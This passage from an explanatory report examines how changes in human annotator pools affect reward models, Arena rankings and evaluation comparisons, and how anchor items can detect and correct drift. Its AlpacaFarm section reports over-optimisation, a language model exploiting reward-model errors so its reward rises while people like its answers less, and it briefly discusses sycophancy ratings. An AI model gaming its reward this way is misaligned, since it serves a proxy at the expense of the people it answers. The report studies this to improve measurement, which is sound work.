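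It is hard to isolate the annotators' effect by comparing real datasets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on data they had not trained on. A model trained on HelpSteer3 correctly predicted 61.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, while one trained on Anthropic's own data predicted 72.6%. On HelpSteer3's labels, the model trained on Anthropic's data scored 67.8% and the one trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3%. In both cases, the model trained on the other dataset scored nearly 12 percentage points lower. Anthropic's crowdworkers and Nvidia's specialists were very different pools, but the prompts, responses and instructions also differed, so the annotators' share of the gap is unknown.

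### Training on random errors

The training experiments described here either simulated a change in the pool by altering labels or compared models trained on data from different groups of people. None used a pool that had actually changed over time.

The simplest way to simulate a changed annotator pool is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in some of the records. If a share r of annotators click at random, half of their clicks will match the choice they would otherwise have made, so their effect is the same as swapping r/2 of the labels. Swapping 15% of the labels therefore simulates a pool in which 30% of the answers are random.

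Such errors have little effect on reward models' accuracy, the usual measure of their performance. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were swapped, but the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula for random answers implies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, one reward model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped, while the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank steadily. The gap halved with 16% of labels swapped for this model and 33% for a larger one. A team that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

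In the same study, a reward model trained on pure noise ranked responses by length rather than at random. As the human signal weakens, the remaining bias may therefore be systematic.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares random errors with shifts in how annotators use a rating scale. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels and 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomised. With shifted ratings, it ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%. The researchers describe this as remarkably stable, although the low end is close to the 80.4% for partly randomised labels. If they are right, differences in how decisively HelpSteer3's annotators rated responses may matter less than differences in which responses they preferred.

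Real errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, and argues that annotators disagree more on ambiguous prompts. Some of those labels may be sincere minority preferences rather than mistakes. Either way, experiments that swap labels uniformly are reassuring only about carelessness that affects every comparison equally.

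### Over-optimisation in AlpacaFarm

A reward model can look accurate and still contain errors that a language model can exploit. With enough training, the language model's reward keeps rising while people start to like its answers less, which is called over-optimisation. Dubois and colleagues studied how over-optimisation depends on annotators' inconsistency, using an older 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

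AlpacaFarm used labels from MTurk workers, from a simulated pool and from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. The simulated pool had 13 annotators, built from three OpenAI models with varied prompts. To imitate people's inconsistency, the researchers replaced half of the pool's training labels with coin tosses, which reverses about 25% of all its training labels.

Models trained on human labels, or on labels from the noisy simulated pool, improved at first and then got worse as optimisation continued. This decline did not appear with the very consistent labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, so anyone relying on them would have overestimated how long training on human labels could safely continue. Over-optimisation was strongest when the simulation included both random errors and 13 different annotators, but random errors alone also seemed to produce it.

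Human judges then compared the trained models with an older OpenAI model.

| Labels used for training | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| None, before preference training | 44% |
| MTurk workers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

The crowdworkers were much less consistent than GPT-4. A single human label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Yet the crowdworkers' labels produced the model that people liked best. The gap between 55% and 50% is only about two standard errors, and the human judges came from the same small group that had labelled the training data, which probably helped the model trained on those labels. The result is still evidence against treating consistency as a substitute for the right preferences. Noise did matter, however, since the model trained on the noisy simulated pool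 was no better than before preference training.

### Simulated changes in preference

A new pool may also have consistently different preferences. *Right Now, Wrong Then* simulates changes in preferences over 100 time steps and tests a version of direct preference optimization that gives older labels less weight. Each step back multiplies a label's weight by γ. With γ at 0.95, a weight halves in about 14 steps, and a label from 50 steps ago has about 8% of a new label's weight.

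The researchers created the drift in three ways. In one experiment, they gradually moved from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. In another, one reward model supplied the early labels and another the later ones. In the third, they moved from labels based on helpfulness to labels based on safety. The survey answers came from real people, but the change over time was artificial in every case.

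On the survey questions, the discounted method predicted the latest preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the standard method. When preferences changed late and on most comparisons, the difference reached 20 percentage points. The standard method treats preferences from before and after the change as one noisy set, so it mostly learns whichever are more common. When there was no drift, discounting did not worsen performance.

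These gains may not carry over to ordinary changes of pool. In the experiment with two reward models, discounting offered little advantage unless the models disagreed on more than 70% of the comparisons. By contrast, MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on only 9.2% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous. In the experiment on helpfulness and safety, the researchers also set γ using the date of the change, which a real project might not know.

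Discounting older labels also assumes that the newest labels are the most reliable. If annotators have started to skim or copy from a chatbot, discounting gives the most weight to the worst labels.

### Training on labels from different groups of people

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used real crowd labels to study the effects of a larger and more varied pool. Their annotators compared short recordings of simulated robots rather than chatbot answers. The researchers drew pools of 10, 25, 50 and 100 people from the same set of annotators and kept the number of comparisons constant.

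As the annotator pool grew, a standard reward model produced worse robot behaviour. A model that combined four specialised parts differently for each recording was almost unaffected. The two performed about equally well with 10 annotators, but with 100 the specialised model averaged 84.3 on six movement tasks, compared with 77.4 for the standard one. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a single reward model has to compromise between annotators' conflicting criteria.

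The small gap with 10 annotators suggests that the specialised model's larger size was not the only reason it did better. But the model combined its parts based on the recording, not the annotator's identity, so it could not distinguish between two people who disagreed about the same pair. The researchers also scored the robots on fixed tasks such as running, which have a right answer, unlike many chatbot conversations. Finally, the experiment compared pools of different sizes rather than a pool that changed over time, so it at most indicates what might happen if a project expanded its workforce.

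Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence closer to chatbots in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Everyone rated responses from the same set, which avoids the confounding that arises when groups see different material. The researchers then trained versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

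Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White and Black participants' ratings differed by 4.7 points on the same measure. Training on women's rather than men's ratings improved the toxicity result by 3.4 points. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than aggregating by majority vote. A project that changes its aggregation rule and its pool at the same time could easily mistake one effect for the other.

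Ali and colleagues measured the effect of replacing one group entirely with another, on prompts where the groups were especially likely to differ. Ordinary turnover changes the mix of annotators much less. If the effect is proportional to a group's share of the ratings, and full replacement produces a five-point difference between models, a 17-point change in share, like the rise in new MTurk accounts in 2020, would produce a difference of less than one point.

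## Why human-rated evaluations from different years may not be comparable

Drift also affects the evaluations developers use to decide whether a new model is better than the last. Suppose a chatbot scores 4.1 out of 5 with human annotators in 2024, and its successor scores 4.0 in 2026. The successor may be worse, or the 2026 annotators may be stricter, or the prompts may be harder.

Let S(m, a, x) be the average score that annotators a give to model m on prompts x. The change from year 1 to year 2 is the sum of three parts:

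| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Model | S(m₂, a₂, x₂) − S(m₁, a₂, x₂) |
| Annotators | S(m₁, a₂, x₂) − S(m₁, a₁, x₂) |
| Prompts | S(m₁, a₁, x₂) − S(m₁, a₁, x₁) |

The two reported scores, S(m₂, a₂, x₂) and S(m₁, a₁, x₁), show the total change but not how much of it came from the model, the annotators, or the prompts. A developer can measure the model's effect by running the old model again in 2026 and having the same annotators judge both models on the same prompts. Separating the effects of the annotators and the prompts is harder, because the 2024 annotators would have to judge responses to the 2026 prompts. The scheduled closure of MTurk makes that impractical for evaluations that used its workers.

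If the prompts haven't changed and the developer has kept the old model's answers, new annotators can rate those answers again, which makes it easier to separate changes in the model from changes in the annotators. Suppose the old model originally scored 4.1, and the 2026 annotators give its saved answers 3.7 and its successor's answers 4.0. The successor is then 0.3 points better than the old model, and the annotators are 0.4 points stricter. Without the rescoring, the improvement would have looked like a decline of 0.1 points.

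### One set of stories, three groups of workers

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had MTurk workers rate 200 short stories by Reddit users on several qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. They ran the task on three weekdays with different workers each time, but kept the stories, the entry requirements and the approximate time of day the same. Another group rated stories that GPT-2, an early language model, had written from the same prompts.

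| Annotators | Stories | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, day 2 | Human | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, day 3 | Human | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Other workers | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers who saw both together | Human | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers who saw both together | GPT-2 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
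| Three English teachers | Human | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Three English teachers | GPT-2 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

A researcher who had only the third day's ratings could have concluded that GPT-2's stories were as relevant to their prompts as human-written stories. When workers saw both kinds of story together, the gap in their relevance ratings was 0.79 points. Using different workers changed the human-written stories' relevance score by up to 0.25 points, nearly a third of that gap.

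Skimming probably explains some of the variation. Karpinska and colleagues timed the workers and tried excluding those who spent a median of less than 40 seconds per story. This removed between 20% and 72% of the ratings, depending on the experiment. On the second day, the exclusion raised the coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, more than the difference between any two days.

The teachers distinguished clearly between human and GPT-2 stories, even though they rated the two sets a week apart. Karpinska and colleagues recommend using experts whenever possible, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the teachers' advantage came from expertise and how much from practice and continuity. The same three teachers rated both sets, so they could apply the same standards a week later, whereas every group of workers was new. The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on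 a standard, and most workers rated only one or two.

### Repeats of published evaluations

ReproHum, a British-funded project, has had laboratories repeat human evaluations from published papers on language processing, using details that the original researchers supplied. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the project's researchers, found "worryingly low" reproducibility in both scores and conclusions. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight more repeats, in what is probably the last edition of the series.

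In one evaluation, five people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5.

| Source of the questions and answers | Original score | Repeat score |
|---|---|---|
| New system | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 3.14 |
| Reference examples | 4.95 | 4.38 |

The ranking was the same both times, but every score was more than half a point lower in the repeat. Anyone who compared the new system's original score with the references' repeat score would have concluded that the system had beaten the examples it was meant to match.

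In other repeats, even the ranking of the systems changed. In one, two annotators checked definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. The original pair agreed that there were errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems, while the new pair's figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. In another, annotators scored six systems from 0 to 100 on how well they preserved a sentence's meaning. The top system in the original evaluation scored 90, but it scored 46 in the repeat and came last.

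Evaluations in which annotators compared systems with each other were more reproducible on average than direct ratings. Belz and colleagues measure reproducibility by the spread of the repeated scores as a percentage of their average, corrected for small samples. Across three years of repeats, the mean was 16% for comparisons and 23% for direct ratings. Evaluations with more annotators and fewer answer options also tended to be more reproducible, so the comparison format may not fully explain the difference. Still, in one side-by-side evaluation of two summarisation systems, one repeat agreed with the original about which was better and another reversed the result.

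### How a rebuilt test set became harder

Annotators also help decide which items go into a test, and small differences at that stage can be mistaken for a change in the models. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. Its creators kept a candidate photograph of a goldfish, for example, if a large majority of MTurk workers selected it as correct. The share of workers who select a photograph is called its selection frequency.

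For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original steps as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original, a loss equal to about five years of progress. They also built two other versions from the same candidate images.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
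|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each one | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the first version was not a fair match for the original photographs, although the originals' average of 71% in the same measurement had made it look like one. The matching relied on the choices of about ten workers per photograph, which give only a noisy estimate of the photograph's true selection frequency.

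Suppose, as a simplified example, that 90% of workers would select an easy photograph and 60% would select a hard one. Easy photographs make up 80% of the original set but only 20% of the new candidates. Of the photographs that exactly eight of ten workers selected, about 86% in the original set are easy, compared with 29% among the candidates. Matching photographs by these counts therefore makes the new test harder, even though the average counts are the same.

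Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the rebuilt one. They estimate that this difference accounts for 8.1 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy that had looked like a decline in the models' performance.

This explanation does not require any change in the annotators. But the remeasurement also shows how much a new set-up can change the results. After Engstrom and colleagues introduced worker screening and changed the mix of photographs on each page, the selection frequency of the original photographs rose from 71% to 85%. Comparing their 85% with the earlier figure for the rebuilt set would have given a gap of 12 points instead of 4.5. The smaller gap is more trustworthy because the same workers saw both sets mixed together.

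The models ranked almost the same on both test sets, so a researcher could have used either one to find the best model. But the two sets would have given very different estimates of that model's accuracy.

### Rising standards on Arena

Visitors to the voting site Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena) write a prompt and receive answers from two anonymous models. They then pick the better answer, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. The voters, prompts and models all change over time.

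*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall and, for the same pair, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

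Harder prompts seem to explain little of the rise. Adjusting for language, difficulty, length and other recorded features only reduced it to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 points a month on easy, single-turn English prompts. The public data do not include the prompts, so changes in them that these features miss could still contribute to the rise.

Voter turnover does not explain the rise in "both are bad" votes either. Among voters active for at least a month, the same person's rate of these votes on the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month. The data identify voters by internet address, so some "voters" may be several people in one office or household.

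Chen and colleagues think that better AI raised people's expectations. That is plausible, but the models on Arena improved so steadily that the data can't separate rising expectations from anything else that grew over the same months. For example, voters may also have learned to read more closely and notice more faults.

Whatever the cause, the effect hid a great deal of progress from anyone who followed only the share of "both are bad" votes. That share was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the average model on Arena by then would have been expected to score about 78% against the average model from May 2023.

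The rise was largely common to all models. Of 18 models with enough votes, 17 showed a significant increase, averaging 1.40 points a month. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes estimated using other models' pairs, the average fell to 0.19.

Choices between the two answers were steadier. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, with an uncertainty of about two points either way over those months. That share was four to six points lower than in May 2023, but most of the fall came early, when Arena had few votes and few models, so it is weak evidence that preferences changed. Still, other periods may not have been as steady as 2024.

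### What Arena corrects for

Arena reweights its scores to account for how often it shows each model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that this keeps the scores unbiased whatever frequencies Arena chooses. The reweighting does not correct for changes in who votes or what they ask.

Outsiders can check some of Arena's work. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, the company has released its ranking code and a fraction of its data, and has logged changes to its methods since July 2025. The log includes changes that could affect comparisons over time. On 26 October 2026, for example, Arena began to count votes from its Agent Mode in its ranking of image models (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*). People who use that mode may differ from other voters or ask for different images, so a model's score could move for that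 reason alone. Visitors can filter for these votes to examine the effect.

Critics have focused more on AI companies than on voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and could withhold the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also argues that retiring models makes the rankings unreliable. This criticism is the most relevant to drift, because a retired model receives no new votes and its score still reflects the voters and prompts from before its retirement. Arena says that it may retire a model if, for example, there is a newer one in the same series, and that it lists retirements publicly.

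The top of the ranking is especially fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing a few votes can change which models come first, and cites a case study in which votes from apathetic or arbitrary annotators shifted the rankings. A modest change in who votes could also shift the rankings.

### Ratings of harm and sycophancy

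Alignment evaluations often ask annotators for absolute judgments, such as whether a response is harmful or sycophantic (tells users what they want to hear). These judgments are more like Arena's "both are bad" votes than its choices between answers, so a change in annotators' standards could affect them directly.

The share of responses flagged as harmful can fall between years because annotators have become more lenient, even if the newer model is more harmful. Suppose annotators flag 10% of a model's responses as harmful in 2024 and 6% of its successor's in 2026. If the 2026 annotators would have flagged only 5% of the old model's responses, the successor is slightly more harmful by their standards.

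No published study appears to have had a new pool rescore an old evaluation of harm or sycophancy, so the size of this effect is unknown and its direction is uncertain. Arena's voters became harder to please, but annotators who read a lot of harmful text might get used to it. For sycophancy, the nearest evidence is a month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which people's preference for warm chatbots faded. If a developer measured sycophancy by how much annotators enjoyed flattery, the problem might look smaller with experienced annotators than with new ones.

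### LLM judges with old validations

Some developers avoid this problem by using an LLM judge. If they keep exactly the same version of the judge, its standards can't drift, and its scores from different years are comparable in a way that human scores often aren't. The same model name doesn't guarantee the same version. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than in March.

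A fixed judge can still become a poor substitute for people. Suppose it matches 80% of the 2024 pool's choices between two responses, and the 2026 pool would reverse 10% of those choices. If reversals are equally common where the judge was right and where it was wrong, its agreement with the new pool is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

or 74%. A developer who still quotes the original 80% would be overstating how well the judge represents current annotators. The loss would be larger if the new pool mostly changed its mind on comparisons that the judge had got right.

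The result of validating an LLM judge can also depend heavily on which people the developer recruited. Belz and colleagues had LLMs repeat the annotators' task from the evaluation of scientific definitions. The error rates they produced for the three systems correlated at 0.98 with the original annotators' figures but at −0.16 with the repeat annotators'.

Belz and colleagues take the LLMs' agreement as a sign that the original result is probably closer to the truth. This may be right, since the new pair hardly distinguished between the three systems. But a developer can't use that reasoning to validate an LLM judge, because it assumes the LLMs are good judges. With only three systems, either correlation could also be largely due to chance. Jha's finding that three judges agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts is another reason to report whose labels a judge was tested on, and when.

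### Human baselines and the people who refuse to work without AI

Some evaluations compare AI with people working unaided, but these human baselines are becoming harder to collect. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found this when it repeated a study of programmers (METR, 2026). In both rounds, experienced open-source developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

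In the first round, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second round began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

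The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, since the developers and tasks that would have benefited most were missing. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on four of ten equally long tasks and 5% on the other six. The average saving is 23%, but if developers hold back two of the four tasks that benefit most, the measured saving is 16%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective.

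This study measured productivity, so it is only indirect evidence about annotation. But a project that forbids annotators to use AI may run into the same problem. In 2022, the rule would have excluded almost nobody. In 2026, it might exclude many people who are used to working with AI, and the remaining volunteers could differ from the earlier pool in other ways. The "unaided human" scores from the two years would then come from different kinds of people. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

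A human baseline also needs to come from the same test items as the model's score. Recht and colleagues rebuilt a second image test, CIFAR-10, and models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new version. In a small check on the images that were hardest for models, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones. A model that matched people on the original test could therefore score below them on the new one.

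### How far side-by-side comparisons help

Drift probably matters much less when the same annotators compare two models side by side in one wave, because strictness that lowers both models' scores equally doesn't change the difference between them.

The evidence mostly supports this. MTurk workers recognised GPT-2's weaknesses once they saw its stories beside human ones, and Arena's voters chose the stronger model about as often in 2024 as before, although they rejected more pairs outright. A side-by-side test in a single wave of annotation is usually enough to show a developer whether this month's model is better than last month's.

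The protection is weaker when annotators change what they value. Annotators who have grown tired of long answers will take more points off the longer response, so the change no longer cancels out. Rankings of closely matched models are also vulnerable, and Jha's calculations suggest that at least one pair becomes likely to trade places as more models score within the same range.

A change in strictness alone can affect a ranking if the scoring formula counts votes that reject both answers. Chen and colleagues' ratings count such a vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model always wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If those votes fall from 70% to 55% of the total, about as much as they did on Arena in 2024, the model's score drops from 61.7% to 59.2%. Its Elo lead shrinks from 83 points to 64, even though it still wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner.

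A ranking that combines comparisons from different years has no protection against changes in the annotator pool. Suppose the 2024 pool prefers model A to model B 60% of the time. By 2026, A has been retired, and a new pool prefers model C to B 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry ranking of all these votes rates A and C equally, because both beat B by the same margin. But if the new pool would have split evenly between A and B, the same formula implies that it would prefer C to A 60% of the time. To check, the developer needs the 2026 pool to compare A and C directly, which is possible only if someone has kept A or its answers.

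## Detecting drift and linking data from different pools

A team that suspects drift can start by having its new annotators relabel a set of unchanged old comparisons, called anchor items. To separate drift from the effect of new instructions, the team can give a random half of the new annotators the old instructions when they label the anchor items.

Most of the evidence on linking different groups of judges comes from medical exams, school tests and consumer surveys, where the problem arose long before it did in AI development.

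### Choosing anchor items

Anchors should cover the same subjects as the rest of the wave, because a set of only trivia questions can't show that annotators have changed how they judge relationship advice.

Anchors limited to comparisons with a clear winner would miss many changes in taste, because different pools tend to agree on those pairs. But people's labels on close comparisons are unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Their "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better".

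Choosing anchors by their first labels can also create the appearance of drift. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the better response in half of the comparisons, and 60% do in the other half. If a project selects only the comparisons on which its first three annotators all chose the better response, support in those labels is 100%. A fourth annotator from the same pool would choose the better response only about 83% of the time, so the selection alone produces a 17-point fall.

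Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, simulated this problem in exam marking. Testing programmes often choose old answers for rescoring so that every score is equally represented. The usual statistical test then found drift far too often when marking had not changed. Choosing answers in proportion to the original scores avoided the problem. Another solution was to compare the new scores with second scores from the original marking period, separately for each original score. This kept the average false-alarm rate at about 2% or less. A preference project can use the second solution by collecting two labels for each candidate anchor in the first wave, then using one to select anchors and the other as the baseline.

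### A worked correction

Suppose annotators in the first wave compare an old model's responses with a fixed set of reference responses and choose the old model's 70% of the time. In the second wave, a new pool chooses the old model's responses in 62% of the same comparisons. The new pool also compares a new model's responses with the references and chooses the new model's 64% of the time. The new model did slightly better than the old one with the same annotators, but it would look worse if its 64% were compared with the original 70%.

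One way to put the new model on the first wave's scale is to assume that the new pool lowers every win rate by the same amount in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The anchors' log-odds fell from 0.847 to 0.490, a shift of 0.357. The new model's 64% win rate is 0.575 in log-odds. Adding the shift gives about 0.933, or a win rate of about 72%.

Alternatively, the new pool may contain more people who answer at random. The anchors' lead over an even split shrank from 20 points to 12, which is 60% of its original size. Dividing the new model's 14-point lead by 0.6 gives 23.3 points, or a corrected win rate of about 73%.

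The two corrections give nearly the same result because the new model's win rate is close to the anchors'. They would differ much more for a very strong or very weak model. The table shows what each explanation predicts for anchors with different win rates in the first wave.

| First-wave win rate | Second wave, constant shift | Second wave, more random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 74% |
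| 70% | 62% | 62% |
| 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 30% | 23% | 38% |

A project can therefore check which of the two explanations fits if its anchors span this whole range, but not if they all start near 70%.

### How many anchor labels a project needs

With 200 independent anchor labels, the 62% has a standard error of 3.4 points. Changing it by one standard error moves the corrected win rate from 72% to about 69% or 75%. If the original 70% also rests on 200 labels, the eight-point fall is 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. The uncertainty is somewhat smaller when both waves judge the same comparisons, but larger when a few annotators supply most of the labels.

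Getting the standard error of the change down to one percentage point would take about 4,500 anchor labels in each wave. This number depends on the required precision, not on the size of the wave. Two hundred anchor labels are 20% of a 1,000-label wave but only 0.2% of a 100,000-label wave.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows that a small set of repeated items can be too small to confirm drift. Two annotators labelled whether sentences in research papers were annoying, and each saw 80 hidden repeats. One annotator labelled 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which she labelled on a different day. Two of her repeated items changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which is too few to tell a real change from chance. Because the sentences appeared in random order, any change in her standards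 affected every group of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the overall rates.

### Checking anchors repeatedly

Testing anchors after every delivery raises the risk of a false alarm, because chance variation can look like drift in any one of the tests. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this problem with LLM judges. It used responses with fixed human labels to tell whether a fall in a product's score came from the product or from a change in the judge. The product could not affect those responses, so only the judge could change the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

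Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. A simplified version for the anchors above starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time an annotator picks the old model's response, the project multiplies the stake by 0.88, and otherwise by 1.28. If the true rate is still 70%, gains and losses balance:

0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 1.28 = 1

The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the project checks. If the rate has fallen to 62%, the stake will typically reach 20 after about 200 labels. A second stake with the bets reversed would detect a rise.

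In Li's experiments, this kind of test identified a new version of the judge in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt lowered the product's scores, the test correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Human annotators are harder to monitor, partly because the first pool's 70% rate is only an estimate. If the true rate was always 65%, the test would eventually report a change that never happened.

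### How anchors wear out

An LLM judge can score the same response repeatedly without remembering it, but annotators may recognise a comparison and repeat their earlier choice, making their labels look steadier than their preferences are. Publishing the anchors adds another risk, because annotators might consult a chatbot that has learned the original labels from its training data.

Anchors also become less relevant over time. If annotators in 2026 find both responses from a 2023 model poor, the one they prefer may be weak evidence of how they judge current models. A project can replace some anchors in each wave, as long as two successive pools label every new anchor.

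However, error accumulates when each wave is linked only to the one before it. If the links have independent errors, each with a standard error of 4.7 points, as with 200 anchor labels per wave in the example, a chain of four links has a standard error of 9.4 points. A reserve of anchors that only the first pool has seen can link the first wave directly to the fifth, but the project has to collect the first pool's labels while that pool still exists.

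### Linking exams and examiners

Testing organisations use a similar design, which the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) calls "nonequivalent groups with anchor test", when different groups of candidates sit different versions of an exam. Both versions include some of the same questions. Analysts use the answers to these to measure how far the groups differ in ability, and can then separate that difference from the difficulty of the rest of each version. Ricker and von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results*, found that bias tended to grow when there were fewer shared questions. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* tested overlaps of 18% to 40%, which is more than most preference projects would want to pay for.

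The closest parallel to preference labelling is an exam in which people judge a performance. At Keele University in England, medical students move between short simulated consultations while an examiner scores each one from 6 to 27. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, inserted videos of the same performances early in some examiners' sessions and late in others'. The videos averaged 19.9 early and 18.6 late. Because the performances were identical, the examiners must have become stricter. This drift appeared in the scores for the repeated videos but not in the full set of exam scores.

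The direction of such drift varies. Yeates and colleagues cite one exam in which scores rose by 8.8% of the scale from the first station to the last, and another in which they fell by about 3% between the first and last groups of students. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) followed essay markers over five periods and found that their strictness drifted towards the average.

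Drift may also matter very little. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that some markers became stricter and others more lenient, but the combined effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. scores tests commercially, so it has an interest in this result, but the result is plausible.

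### Six points between groups of examiners

In *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) linked eight groups of examiners at two hospitals through shared videos. The groups had judged different students, so nobody could tell from the exam scores alone whether a group was strict or its students were weak. The researchers filmed students at each of 16 stations, selected four videos per station, and invited every examiner to score the four from their own station. They then fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the students' ability, the stations' difficulty and the examiners' strictness.

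A student of the same ability would have scored 75.1% with the strictest group and 82.0% with the most lenient. Raw averages were a misleading guide to which groups were strict. The group with the lowest average was the second most lenient, which suggests that it had weaker students. In preference labelling, a vendor whose annotators give a new model a low win rate may likewise have received harder comparisons.

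Adjusting for examiner strictness moved only one of 126 students from a pass to a fail, but about 27% changed rank by at least a tenth of the class. The adjustments are uncertain, since examiners completed only 47% of the video scoring. An earlier analysis, *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, deleted some of the video scores from a previous exam to see how much the adjustments changed. Three videos per examiner gave much the same adjustments as four, but fewer videos or low participation made the adjustments less stable.

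*Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024) used simulations to test whether adjusting scores for differences between examiners makes them more accurate. When the examiners at two schools were equally strict on average, adjustment barely helped or made scores less accurate. When average strictness differed by 20% of the scale, adjustment cut the error by up to 71% and made scores more accurate for up to 93% of students.

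The same trade-off applies to anchor items. With 200 anchor labels in each wave, the estimated change has a standard error of about 4.7 points. If the true drift is only two points, a full correction will usually add more error than it removes. Such a project should report the anchor results and leave the scores uncorrected.

### Running the old and new methods in parallel

Survey organisations have dealt with a related problem when changing how they reach people. The University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers, which have tracked Americans' views of the economy since 1946, moved from phone to web interviews in 2024. Hsu (2024), in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release*, describes how, in preparation, a separate web version ran alongside the official phone version for seven years. Web interviews then made up 25% of the official sample in April, 50% in May,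 75% in June and all of it from July.

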